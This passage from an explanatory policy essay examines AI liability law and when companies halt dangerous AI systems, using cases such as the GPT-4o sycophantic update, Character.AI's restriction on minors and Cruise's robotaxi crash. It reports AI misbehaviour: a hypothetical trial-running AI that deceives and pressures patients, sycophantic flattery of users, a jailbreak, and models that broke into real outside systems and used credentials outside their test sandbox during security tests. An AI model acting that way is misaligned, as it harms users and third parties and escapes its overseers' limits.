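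Many liability policies pay for injuries that happen during the policy year, whenever the victims sue, so different insurers may cover different years. An insurer that took over this January would not pay for last year's injuries and would want a prompt halt, while last year's insurer would want the company to say as little as possible. A separate policy for business lost during a halt, similar to the recall insurance that some manufacturers buy, would also help by covering part of the cost of stopping.

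Ordinary business insurance is becoming less dependable for AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, using wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the industry. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and several insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling a specialist policy that covers legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than it did when they assessed it. The policy suits a chatbot that deteriorates, but it may not cover a defect that was present from the beginning.

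### Weil's proposal for uninsurable disasters

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that courts should make AI companies pay for the risk of disasters that haven't happened. He explains the idea in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. His argument has five steps:

1. Some disasters would leave nobody able to sue or to collect. Human extinction is the extreme case, but courts might also stop functioning, or the damages might exceed anything that companies and insurers could pay.
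2. A company therefore expects to pay much less than the harm it risks, even if courts fully compensate every victim who can sue.
3. Some smaller incidents show that the same system could have done far worse.
4. When victims sue over such an incident, the court should add punitive damages for the larger risk that the company took. The damages should be higher if the precautions that would have prevented the incident would also have reduced the larger risk.
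5. A company that expects these damages will take more care before it releases a system, even if no incident ever happens.

Weil's example of such an incident is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and some become ill. The developer didn't want this and couldn't have been sure before release that the system would misbehave only on such a small scale.

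In a hypothetical version, the system has a 20 percent chance of causing an incident like this, with $50 million in compensation, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. The second risk amounts to 100 expected deaths, or $1 billion at $10 million per life, roughly the figure American regulators use. If the company would never pay for the larger disaster, it expects to pay only $10 million. Weil's approach would add $5 billion in punitive damages when the smaller incident happens, because a 20 percent chance of paying $5 billion adds $1 billion to the company's expected payment, matching the expected harm from the larger disaster.

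Suppose the company could halve both risks with a $300 million precaution, such as more testing or waiting for better methods of inspecting the model before release. Under ordinary compensation, the precaution would save the company only $5 million in expected damages, so the company wouldn't take it. The added damages would raise that saving to $505 million, which is more than the precaution costs, so the company would take it.

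The added damages don't deter a company that can't pay $5 billion. Weil therefore wants governments to require liability insurance that covers the worst harm a system could plausibly do. This would also help with executives who don't believe in catastrophic risks, because they would have to persuade an insurer. But he understood that the largest policies covered around $10 billion, enough to compensate for about 1,000 deaths. Punitive damages would have to address the risk beyond what insurers could cover.

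### Objections to Weil's proposal

American law doesn't currently allow such damages. Courts require malice or recklessness, and $5 billion would be 100 times the compensation in the example, far beyond the usual constitutional limit. With punitive damages at nine times compensation, the $300 million precaution would save the company only $50 million. Weil told AXRP that judges probably won't start allowing larger awards on their own, and noted that they hadn't followed Polinsky and Shavell either. He thinks state legislatures could remove the malice requirement, and that a clear statute might ease the constitutional problem by warning companies in advance.

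Weil also proposes a smaller change, that courts treat the training and release of some AI systems as abnormally dangerous activities. Judges already apply strict liability to such activities, including blasting with explosives. Under that rule, victims of AI systems could win compensation without showing which precaution the developer had neglected. Weil doesn't expect courts to make this change soon, but they could do so without new legislation.

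The chance of a disaster that has never happened is also very hard to estimate. In the interview, Weil mentions a system with a one in a million chance of causing human extinction. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, the expected loss from that risk alone is $80 billion. If another expert persuaded the jury that the chance was one in a billion, the figure would be $80 million, and nobody could check afterwards which expert was right.

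Weil replies that juries don't need to be accurate as long as their errors don't lean consistently in one direction. Weil also argues that juries would decide what a developer should have known about its system when it released it, which is a narrower question than whether AI will destroy the world, and that regulators who write safety rules need to know both how large the risk is and what to do about it. The comparison with regulation is fair. The claim about errors is weaker, because without past disasters for comparison, nobody can tell whether juries' estimates are consistently too high or too low. Viscusi's mock jurors also struggled to apply a much simpler formula.

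The economist Robin Hanson has suggested limiting jurors' discretion with a checklist of warning signs, with damages rising by a fixed formula for each sign the incident displayed. Weil considers that formula arbitrary and points out that many of the signs can be present to varying degrees. He would accept a formula in legislation if researchers found one that tracked the danger well.

A company could also prevent the small incidents without reducing the risk of a disaster. The developer in the clinical trial example could stop its system from contacting patients, which would prevent the lawsuits but leave the system just as likely to deceive people elsewhere. Weil shares this worry, so the fourth step of the argument puts most of the punitive damages on incidents whose prevention would also make a disaster less likely. If blocking access to patients was an easy fix that did nothing about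 deception, the damages for that incident should be smaller, and the company would gain less by preventing only incidents of that kind.

This answer works only if courts can tell a superficial fix from a real one, which AI researchers often can't do. It also doesn't help when no smaller incident precedes a disaster. Weil accepts that some dangerous systems might produce no near misses, and says other policies would have to deal with those systems.

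The proposal could make halting less attractive to a company that has already had an incident. Suppose nobody has yet traced the patients' illnesses to the AI system, and there is a 50 percent chance that outsiders will. If a public halt would make that discovery certain, halting adds about $2.5 billion to what the company expects to pay for the incident. Running the system for another year adds a 20 percent chance of a second incident, also with a 50 percent chance of discovery, which adds only about $0.5 billion. The company would therefore keep running a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, unless the law reduced its liability for stopping and reporting what had happened.

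## What AI companies have done when their systems proved dangerous

If Ben-Shahar is right, we should expect a company to stop a system quickly when it has done little harm, and slowly when it has done a lot of harm that nobody has traced to it. Since 2023, companies have publicly stopped or restricted enough AI systems that we can compare a few cases with that prediction.

### OpenAI's flattering update

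On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Along with several other changes, this weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the model did well on the standard tests, none of which tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

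The problem was obvious by Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about a day. No family had sued the company over a death until the Raines did in August.

A five-day-old update has had little time to do harm. At the worked example's rate of $20 million a month, five days of harm comes to about $3 million, and the announcement effect is less than $1 million. The halt also cost the company little, because the earlier version was ready and few users had grown attached to the new one. Ben-Shahar's model predicts a quick halt here, as does almost any other account of how companies behave.

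OpenAI was surprisingly frank about its reasons. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, called the update overly flattering. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. It also mentioned that staff had had "discussions about risks related to sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while", which a company thinking only about lawsuits would have left out. Adam Raine died on 11 April, before the update, so his family can't blame the update for his death. But their lawyers can quote the remark as evidence that OpenAI already knew about the risk in older versions.

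The March version that OpenAI rolled back to was still sycophantic, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima.

### Character.AI's restriction on minors

Character.AI took much longer to act. Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, and his mother sued in October. On the day she filed the suit, the company introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

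*Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes a later lawsuit by two Texas families, who say a chatbot suggested that killing one's parents could be a reasonable response to limits on screen time. Journalists also found a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child.

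On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and lower that limit over the following weeks. They could still use the characters to make videos and stories. The restriction affected about 10 percent of the app's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In the statement SiliconANGLE quotes, the company said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators. The Federal Trade Commission was then examining how chatbots from seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, affected children.

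Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families, praised the restriction and said he hadn't seen a company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). In the same article, Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, pointed out that the change wouldn't end the existing suits because it couldn't undo what had already happened. Meetali Jain, whose organisation also represents families, objected that the restriction left in place the design features that make users, including adults, dependent. She also told Nolan that the company hadn't dealt with the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who relied on the chatbots.

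Ten weeks later, Kentucky's attorney general cited the restriction against the company in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), alleging that the company had removed only one feature and that children could get it back by entering a false birthdate. Kentucky did not treat the restriction as a confession, as Ben-Shahar's model predicts, but as evidence that the company was still doing too little, a criticism that a company can answer by restricting more.

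The months before the first suit fit the model better. Character.AI did not make its first changes for minors until the day Setzer's story became a public legal claim, when the changes could no longer alert anyone to the claim. But the company may not have known about his death for much of that time, and any company has reason to announce safety measures on a day of bad publicity.

The announcement effect doesn't easily explain why Character.AI took another year to impose the broader restriction, since the families' accusations were already public. The company was already losing money and would not have wanted to lose a tenth of its users. It also had to introduce a way of checking ages.

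Nobody had ordered Character.AI to adopt the restriction, so a new owner could undo it. After the company filed for bankruptcy, a coalition of 40 attorneys general warned the court about this risk, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Newspapers were reporting on users with delusions at the time, but the Raines didn't sue until about three weeks after the launch. Many users were furious at losing the model, and OpenAI quickly restored it for paying subscribers.

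OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an October livestream that GPT-4o "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want", but promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then OpenAI faced several lawsuits over deaths, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths*.

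In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models now offered the warmth people had liked. It didn't mention harm or lawsuits. To Vima's article gives a further reason for the decision. People briefed on it said OpenAI officials had told internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain.

The families' lawyers think lawsuits forced the company to act. *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026), from Jain's Tech Justice Law Project, says that OpenAI seemed to want to avoid liability before a possible stock market listing. It also says it was no coincidence that the announcement came one day before a judge allowed the California suits to be combined. The timing is suggestive, but the lawyers have an obvious interest in this explanation, and OpenAI had tried to remove the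 model before any of these families sued.

OpenAI had legal reasons to describe the retirement as routine. Even if *Ault* lets the families tell a jury about the retirement, it helps them less if the company attributed it to low demand than if it attributed it to danger. OpenAI had written openly about mental health in May 2025, before the first death suit, but didn't mention it when announcing the retirement in January 2026. This fits the theory that past harm makes a company guarded. But Altman had spoken openly about harm in October, after the Raines sued, so OpenAI can't have had a strict rule of silence.

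Customers probably delayed the retirement more than liability did. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions, some of them to save the model. Even 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users could be hundreds of thousands of people. But between August and January, OpenAI improved the personality of its newer models, so it had less to lose by removing the old one.

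The halt was also incomplete. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that GPT-4o would stay available through the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. A vulnerable person could therefore still talk to it in another company's app. As long as OpenAI offers a comparable version through the API, the families' experts can also test it without asking OpenAI for access.

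### Cruise's robotaxis

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

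Cruise reported the crash to California regulators and NHTSA. In its early messages to some of them, it said the car had stopped after hitting the woman but didn't mention that it had dragged her, according to Fortune (2024). The next day, Cruise played, or tried to play, a video of the whole crash in meetings with officials, but connection problems kept some of them from seeing the end. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that Cruise's staff hadn't pointed out the dragging aloud, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*.

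On 24 October, California's motor vehicle agency suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise said this was partly because it hadn't disclosed the dragging. The company then paused driverless service everywhere. Its chief executive resigned, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024), and the company later laid off about a quarter of its workforce.

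The omission changed who seemed to be at fault. A human driver had caused the initial accident, so without the dragging, the robotaxi seemed only to have failed to avoid a person thrown in front of it. But the dragging resulted from a dangerous decision by the robotaxi's software, and every other Cruise car used similar software.

When Cruise kept silent about the dragging, it had much more reason to worry about its permits and public image than about product liability. There was only one victim, and she could learn from the crash investigation what had injured her, so telling regulators about the dragging wouldn't have prompted a wave of claims.

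The law firm said the evidence didn't establish that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. But Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to influence its investigation, and accepted a $500,000 fine to resolve the criminal charge, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. In a separate state case over the omissions, Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million and offered to pay $75,000, Fortune (2024) reported. Losing its permits cost Cruise far more, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

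Cruise released the law firm's report, though it had little choice about sharing it with at least one regulator. Cruise told the state's utilities commission that an administrative judge had directed it to attach the report to its settlement request.

### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could offer both again from 1 July.

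The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way around a model's built-in restrictions. Officials were already nervous about hacking because Anthropic had warned that its Mythos models could find thousands of flaws in widely used software. Sherwood News reported that Anthropic played down the jailbreak and said the same technique might work on other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The company sent technical staff to Washington to negotiate.

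Liability played no visible part in this halt. Anthropic stopped because the government ordered it to, and restarted when the government allowed it. An order to one company may achieve little if its rivals' systems have the same flaw. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, a hacker who lost access to Claude for 19 days could have used OpenAI's model instead.

### Break-ins during security tests

Later that summer, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It published them between 30 July and 9 September, along with an assessment that the models' behaviour was misaligned. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

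These incidents happened in testing, so stopping the immediate danger meant stopping a test rather than withdrawing a product. Anthropic continued to develop the Mythos models. Help Net Security reported that a later one, Claude Mythos 5.2, used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5, the model in one of the four incidents.

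Disclosing the intrusion probably carried less legal risk for Anthropic than disclosing that a chatbot had harmed thousands of people. The intrusion affected only a few organisations, and they could look for it in their own records. Anthropic could therefore publish an unflattering account without prompting claims from a large group of people who had never suspected its models.

### Quick halts and slow ones

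The security tests aside, the halts compare as follows.

| What stopped | First known sign | Halt took effect | Extent | Legal pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's driverless taxis | Crash, 2 October 2023 | 24 October 2023 | The whole service | State suspension order |
| GPT-4o update | Testers' doubts, April 2025 | 28–29 April 2025 | One update | No suit over a death |
| Open-ended chat for minors on Character.AI | A user's death, February 2024 | 25 November 2025 | One feature, for one age group | Several suits, federal and state inquiries |
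| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Public complaints, spring 2025 | 13 February 2026 | One older model, still in the API | Suits over deaths and delusions |
| Two Anthropic models | A jailbreak, June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Two models, until 1 July | Federal order |

OpenAI rolled back the GPT-4o update before families began suing over the system. It retired GPT-4o, and Character.AI imposed its restriction, after such suits. All three of these voluntary halts were partial. Cruise and Anthropic stopped under official orders. Only Cruise stopped its whole service, as the order against Anthropic left its other models on sale. This is what one would expect from design-defect law and the cost of a full halt.

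Response times have varied widely. OpenAI withdrew a new update within days, while Character.AI's restriction took effect 21 months after Setzer's death. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for more than nine months after the public complaints began, although the families' lawyers say OpenAI knew about the danger from the start.

But the slow halts don't fit the explanation very well. By the time Character.AI and OpenAI acted, lawsuits and newspapers had already alerted many victims. Others, particularly people with less dramatic injuries, may not have made the connection, but the remaining announcement effect should have been smaller than it was for Vioxx. The slow halts also took away something users had grown attached to, whereas the quick one restored a version they already knew, and that difference alone could account for the timing.

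### Why motives are hard to prove

The clearest statement about legal risk in a court filing concerns Character.AI's bankruptcy. According to Bot Mutiny, the company told the court that "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" had contributed to its inability to support the business in its present form. That suggests the lawsuits burdened the company, but not that they caused its restriction on minors a year earlier.

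In each voluntary halt, the company was under several pressures to stop. When Character.AI restricted minors, it faced suits from families, a federal inquiry, state investigations and bad publicity. The states had begun investigating after the 2024 death suit, so the pressure from regulators came partly from litigation too. A lawsuit can lead to a halt because the company fears damages, but also because journalists and attorneys general can read in the complaint a detailed account of what went wrong. Three voluntary halts, two of them by the same company, are too few to separate these effects.

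The public record also leaves out the most informative cases. It won't include a company that quietly retrains a chatbot to avoid attracting claims, or one that suspects a danger and keeps it secret. Both cases would support Ben-Shahar's theory. The record usually omits systems that companies never released because they feared being sued, which would support the more familiar view that liability makes companies cautious.

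In a rare exception, Google decided not to release LaMDA, an early conversational model, because of unresolved safety and ethical concerns, according to Kentucky's complaint. Noam Shazeer, who had worked on LaMDA, left Google and co-founded Character.AI. Asked in 2023 why Google hadn't released LaMDA, he said that large companies have "concerns around launching products that can say anything", and described the decision as weighing risk against gain. He thought a start-up could move faster. His account fits the prediction that a rich company will be more cautious than a new one with few assets, but he didn't mention lawsuits, and Google had a reputation to protect as well as money to lose.

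The ChatGPT cases could eventually provide better evidence, because the families' lawyers can ask for OpenAI's internal messages about restoring GPT-4o in August 2025 and removing it six months later. If executives discussed how retiring the model would look to a jury, those messages would be the first direct evidence of the announcement effect at an AI company. If they discussed only subscribers and safety, GPT-4o would no longer be one of the most promising examples of the effect.

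## Legal changes that would make prompt halts more likely

In the main worked example, halting costs the chatbot company $200 million, because a company that halts has a 50 percent chance of paying for $400 million of past harm. Continuing costs it $140 million after subtracting its profit. To make the company halt, a new law has to lower the cost of halting, raise the cost of continuing, or give the decision to someone else.

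### Paying less after a prompt halt

A legislature could reduce what a company owes for past harm if the company halts promptly. In the example, any reduction of more than 30 percent makes halting cheaper than continuing. With a 35 percent reduction, halting costs $130 million and continuing costs $140 million.

Ben-Shahar proposes a discount of this kind. In his model, a fraction π of past victims win their lawsuits if there is no recall, and all of them win if there is one. He would therefore have courts award each victim only the fraction π of their losses after a recall. If π is 0.5, twice as many victims win half as much each, so the manufacturer owes the same for past harm whether or not it recalls the product. Courts can't observe π, but he thinks they could estimate it roughly from the rise in lawsuits after a recall.

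Vioxx shows how imprecise that estimate could be. The number of suits rose about seventyfold in the three years after Merck withdrew the drug. A court that attributed the whole rise to the withdrawal would have cut each award by almost 99 percent, even though the withdrawal probably wasn't the only cause.

The discount the company needs also grows with the harm it has already done:

| Past harm | Cost of halting | Net cost of continuing | Discount needed |
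|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | Any |
| $200 million | $100 million | $80 million | More than 20% |
| $400 million | $200 million | $140 million | More than 30% |
| $800 million | $400 million | $260 million | More than 35% |

Most legislators would presumably want to give the biggest discount to the company that stopped earliest. But a discount that shrinks with delay gives a company that has already waited too long little incentive to stop. A flat discount would preserve that incentive, but it would also reward a company that ignored warnings for a year.

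The main objection is that the discount comes out of victims' compensation. Under the 35 percent discount, the past victims of a defective system receive $260 million instead of $400 million. With a 30 percent chance of a defect, their expected loss is $42 million. The halt prevents $60 million of expected future harm, but the company would have paid for that harm anyway. Ben-Shahar concedes that in his model victims' compensation falls by more than the harm they suffer. He replies that late recalls also raise prices and keep useful products off the market, so consumers benefit from earlier recalls in other ways. Those benefits do little for someone the product has already injured, though a halt also spares other people serious injuries that damages could not fully make up for.

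The objection is weaker when the defect might never be discovered. If outsiders discover it only half the time in the example, halting costs the company $120 million and continuing costs $50 million, so the company needs a discount of more than 58 percent to make halting cheaper. With a 60 percent discount, expected compensation falls by $42 million, from $90 million to $48 million, while expected harm falls by $60 million. Victims as a group come out ahead because many of them would never have learned what hurt them without the halt, but those who would have sued anyway still lose.

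A public fund could make up the difference. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report on AI liability, treats quick relief for victims as an approach separate from deterrence. With the 35 percent discount, the fund's expected payout would be $70 million, some of it for claims over injuries the system didn't cause.

A discount can also make a company less careful before launch. In an earlier example, a $3 million safety filter prevented $6 million of harm. A company that expects to halt promptly and claim a 35 percent discount would still install the filter, because it would save $3.9 million in liability. If the company expects a 60 percent discount, the filter would save it only $2.4 million, which is less than the filter costs, so it would leave the filter out.

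One alternative Ben-Shahar considers is for courts to multiply the damages owed by manufacturers that kept selling. Courts would then have to know both π and whether the manufacturer had private information about the danger. He also worries that damages larger than the harm would discourage companies from launching useful products.

The other alternative is to bar claims over products sold before the warning arrived, if a federal agency had approved the product as safe. Past harm then no longer affects the decision, and the chatbot company halts because the $60 million of future claims exceeds its $40 million profit. But the past victims receive nothing. No federal agency approves chatbots, so chatbot companies could not currently qualify for this protection.

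### Protecting incident reviews

A company's report on what went wrong with its system may become the best evidence against the company. In the earlier example, the company had reason to skip a $1 million safety test because a written report of a fault would add $40 million to what it expected to pay for past harm. If the law kept such reports out of court and reduced that $40 million to less than $10 million, the test would be worth running.

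Aviation has protections of this kind. Federal law bars people who sue over a crash from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, although they can use investigators' factual findings. NASA also runs a confidential system in which pilots and others report mistakes, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report within ten days. Flying has become much safer since the system began in 1976, but aircraft and training have also improved, so it is hard to tell how much confidentiality contributed.

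In health care, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects the analyses that hospitals share with patient safety organisations, though patients can still obtain their medical records. The health department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59 percent of general hospitals worked with such an organisation, and that 80 percent of those hospitals thought its feedback had helped prevent harm. The inspector general didn't measure whether injuries fell. Courts have disagreed about how far the protection goes. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court gave patients access to incident reports that a hospital considered protected.

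The University of Michigan's hospitals offer more direct evidence about the announcement effect. In 2001 they began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that the rate of new claims had fallen by about a third and the rate of lawsuits by almost two-thirds. Claims may have been falling for other reasons. Surgical patients also usually know that something went wrong, while chatbot users may not. Still, the result suggests that admitting a mistake needn't lead to many more lawsuits if the admission comes with an offer of payment.

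*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which draws on case studies from fields including aviation and health care, argues that thorough documentation reduces liability for responsible developers. That is probably true of a developer whose records show that it acted quickly. But records would increase the liability of a company that missed a warning for a year, and such a company is the most likely to avoid an honest review.

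Any such protection would deprive victims of useful evidence. A narrow version would cover only the analysis written after an incident and leave chat logs, ordinary messages and earlier test results available to plaintiffs. It could also require the company to give that analysis to a government body. Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Development Act would create a voluntary reporting system for AI safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). If plaintiffs can obtain these reports, a company has little reason to volunteer one about harm that nobody has traced to the company.

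### A duty to stop at defined signs

A legislature could instead require a provider to switch off a feature when certain warning signs appear, and let the provider restore it after fixing the problem. The trigger might be a set number of deaths that coroners link to the feature, or a failure rate on a standard test of how the chatbot responds to suicidal users. In the example, continuing is $60 million cheaper than halting, so an expected penalty above $60 million for failing to switch the feature off would make halting cheaper. If the company thinks it has a 50 percent chance of getting caught, the fine has to exceed $120 million.

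Victims lose no compensation under this approach. It may also shrink the announcement effect, because a company that stops when it reaches a legal threshold admits less than one that stops by choice. If the chance of paying for past harm after a halt fell below 35 percent, the company would halt even without a penalty. However, many federal courts don't apply Rule 407 to steps the government forced a company to take.

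Choosing the signs is difficult. If they come from the company's own tests, the company can avoid them by running fewer tests. Signs that come from outsiders are harder to avoid but arrive later. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would also reach any fixed number of deaths among its users even if it were harmless. It would be fairer to compare the death rate among users with the rate among similar people who don't use the chatbot, but somebody would have to collect the data. Any list of signs will also miss kinds of harm that nobody has thought of yet.

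California's 2025 law on companion chatbots contains a limited duty of this type. An operator must keep its chatbot from engaging with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and people injured by a violation can sue. But because the duty depends on having a protocol, an operator whose protocol works badly may be able to keep its chatbot running.

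### An agency that can order a halt

Three bills in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous AI models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

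In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked the Senate for mandatory standards set by the government, in a letter published by ARI (2026). Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft bill. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to block the release of a dangerous model.

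An agency can stop a system even if the company objects, but this power may do less to encourage voluntary halts. Suppose the company is certain that an agency will order it to stop in a month, and that the order would suggest a defect as strongly as a voluntary halt would. If the company waits, it earns about $3 million but causes about $17 million in additional harm, and it expects to pay for half of that harm. Waiting would cost it about $205 million in total, compared with $200 million for halting now, so it halts. But if the order never comes, continuing costs only $140 million. The company therefore halts voluntarily only if it thinks the chance of an order is above about 92 percent.

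If the agency could also fine the company $50 million for waiting for an order, a 53 percent chance of an order would be enough to make the company halt promptly. GM and Toyota paid penalties for hiding defects, and similar penalties for AI companies would make an agency's threat to order a halt more effective.

An agency also needs to know about the danger, and NHTSA passed up early chances to investigate both the Pinto and GM's ignition switch. Sharkey argues that lawsuits can help regulators by revealing risks that appear only after release, and that agencies can use this information to set stricter requirements. She recommends combining safety review before release with product liability afterwards, and sees liability as a stopgap until such review exists. But lawsuits can't help with harm that no victim has traced to the product.

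### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models how these tools work together. A company has a product that is either good or bad for society. Before launch, it pays for research. It abandons the product if the results make it too doubtful and launches if they make it confident enough. After launch, it keeps getting evidence at no direct cost, and it should withdraw the product if enough of that evidence is bad. Without any rules, the company earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, so it launches immediately and never withdraws.

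The government can make the company pay for the time a bad product spends on the market, order a withdrawal when confidence in the product falls to a set level, or also require approval before launch. Liability alone works perfectly if the company receives all the benefits of a good product and pays for all the harm of a bad one, but less well when others receive some of the benefits.

Suppose a good chatbot earns its company $40 million a year and benefits society by $100 million a year, including that profit. A bad one costs society $150 million a year. Leaving aside the value of waiting for more evidence, the chatbot should be withdrawn when the chance that it is good falls below 60 percent. A company that bore the whole $150 million loss would withdraw it too early, when that chance fell below 79 percent. If liability were set so that a bad chatbot lost the company only $60 million a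 year, the company would withdraw it at the right point. But the company's gains and losses would then be only 40 percent of society's, so it would do too little research before launch.

With an order to withdraw at the same 60 percent, by contrast, the company keeps its earnings until the order comes, so it has more reason to research the product in the first place. If research is cheap, it also launches later than it would under liability, because stronger evidence at launch makes an early withdrawal less likely.

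Henry and colleagues find that the best mix of regulation and liability depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company. When that share is small, the regulator should set approval and withdrawal at their ideal levels and use liability to discourage companies from persisting with poor prospects. When it is large, the regulator should be lenient and drop liability. They consider the share small for most consumer products, large for drugs and in between for aircraft. A free chatbot that millions of people find useful might be closer to drugs.

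But the model assumes that everyone sees the same evidence about the product and that a withdrawal doesn't prompt new claims for past harm. So although it supports giving an agency the power to order withdrawals, it has little bearing on a company that hides what it knows to avoid the announcement effect.

Agencies sometimes promise not to reopen a decision. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study when such a promise makes sense, given that evidence arrives only after an activity begins and the activity is costly to undo. That cost is a weaker reason to make the promise for a chatbot feature than for a merger, because a provider can switch the feature off and restore it within days.

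### Bills that extend liability

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. Its supporters include Encode AI and the Tech Justice Law Project, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. The bill gained two more sponsors in March 2026, but the legislation tracker PolicyRisk still listed it as "Introduced" in August. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

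The AI LEAD Act does not address halts or recalls. Courts would judge a design as of the time of "sale or distribution", so they would still have to decide whether a hosted chatbot is distributed again with each use. Judges could order a company to change its system, rather than leave that choice to the company. The bill also treats a product that violates a safety statute as defective. If Congress required companies to halt their systems at defined warning signs, a company that ignored those signs would therefore find it harder to defend itself against victims' lawsuits.

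The bill would give victims four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. If the deadline were instead fixed from the date of injury, a company could keep quiet while old claims expired. Under the bill, the four years don't begin for victims who couldn't have known the cause, though a public halt would probably start the period for them.

The bill would also cover harm that happened before it became law, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg says could raise fairness and due process concerns. Covering past harm could also delay a halt. If it raised the past harm the company in the worked example might have to pay for from $80 million to $120 million, that company would keep its system running instead of halting it.

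The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This might cover the organisations whose systems AI models broke into during security tests. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

Since January 2026, California has barred the defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously, though defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would go further by making developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, without requiring proof of negligence, a defect or a lack of human control.

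These rules would raise liability whether or not the company stops, so they would encourage a halt when the company has done little harm and could discourage one when it has done a lot. A discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act might do more to punish delay. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), it would require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, and harm is easier to foresee after a warning.

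Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) lists human control mechanisms among the factors courts should consider when deciding whether an AI model is defective. This would give companies a reason to build a reliable off switch, but not necessarily to use it.

### Bills that shield developers

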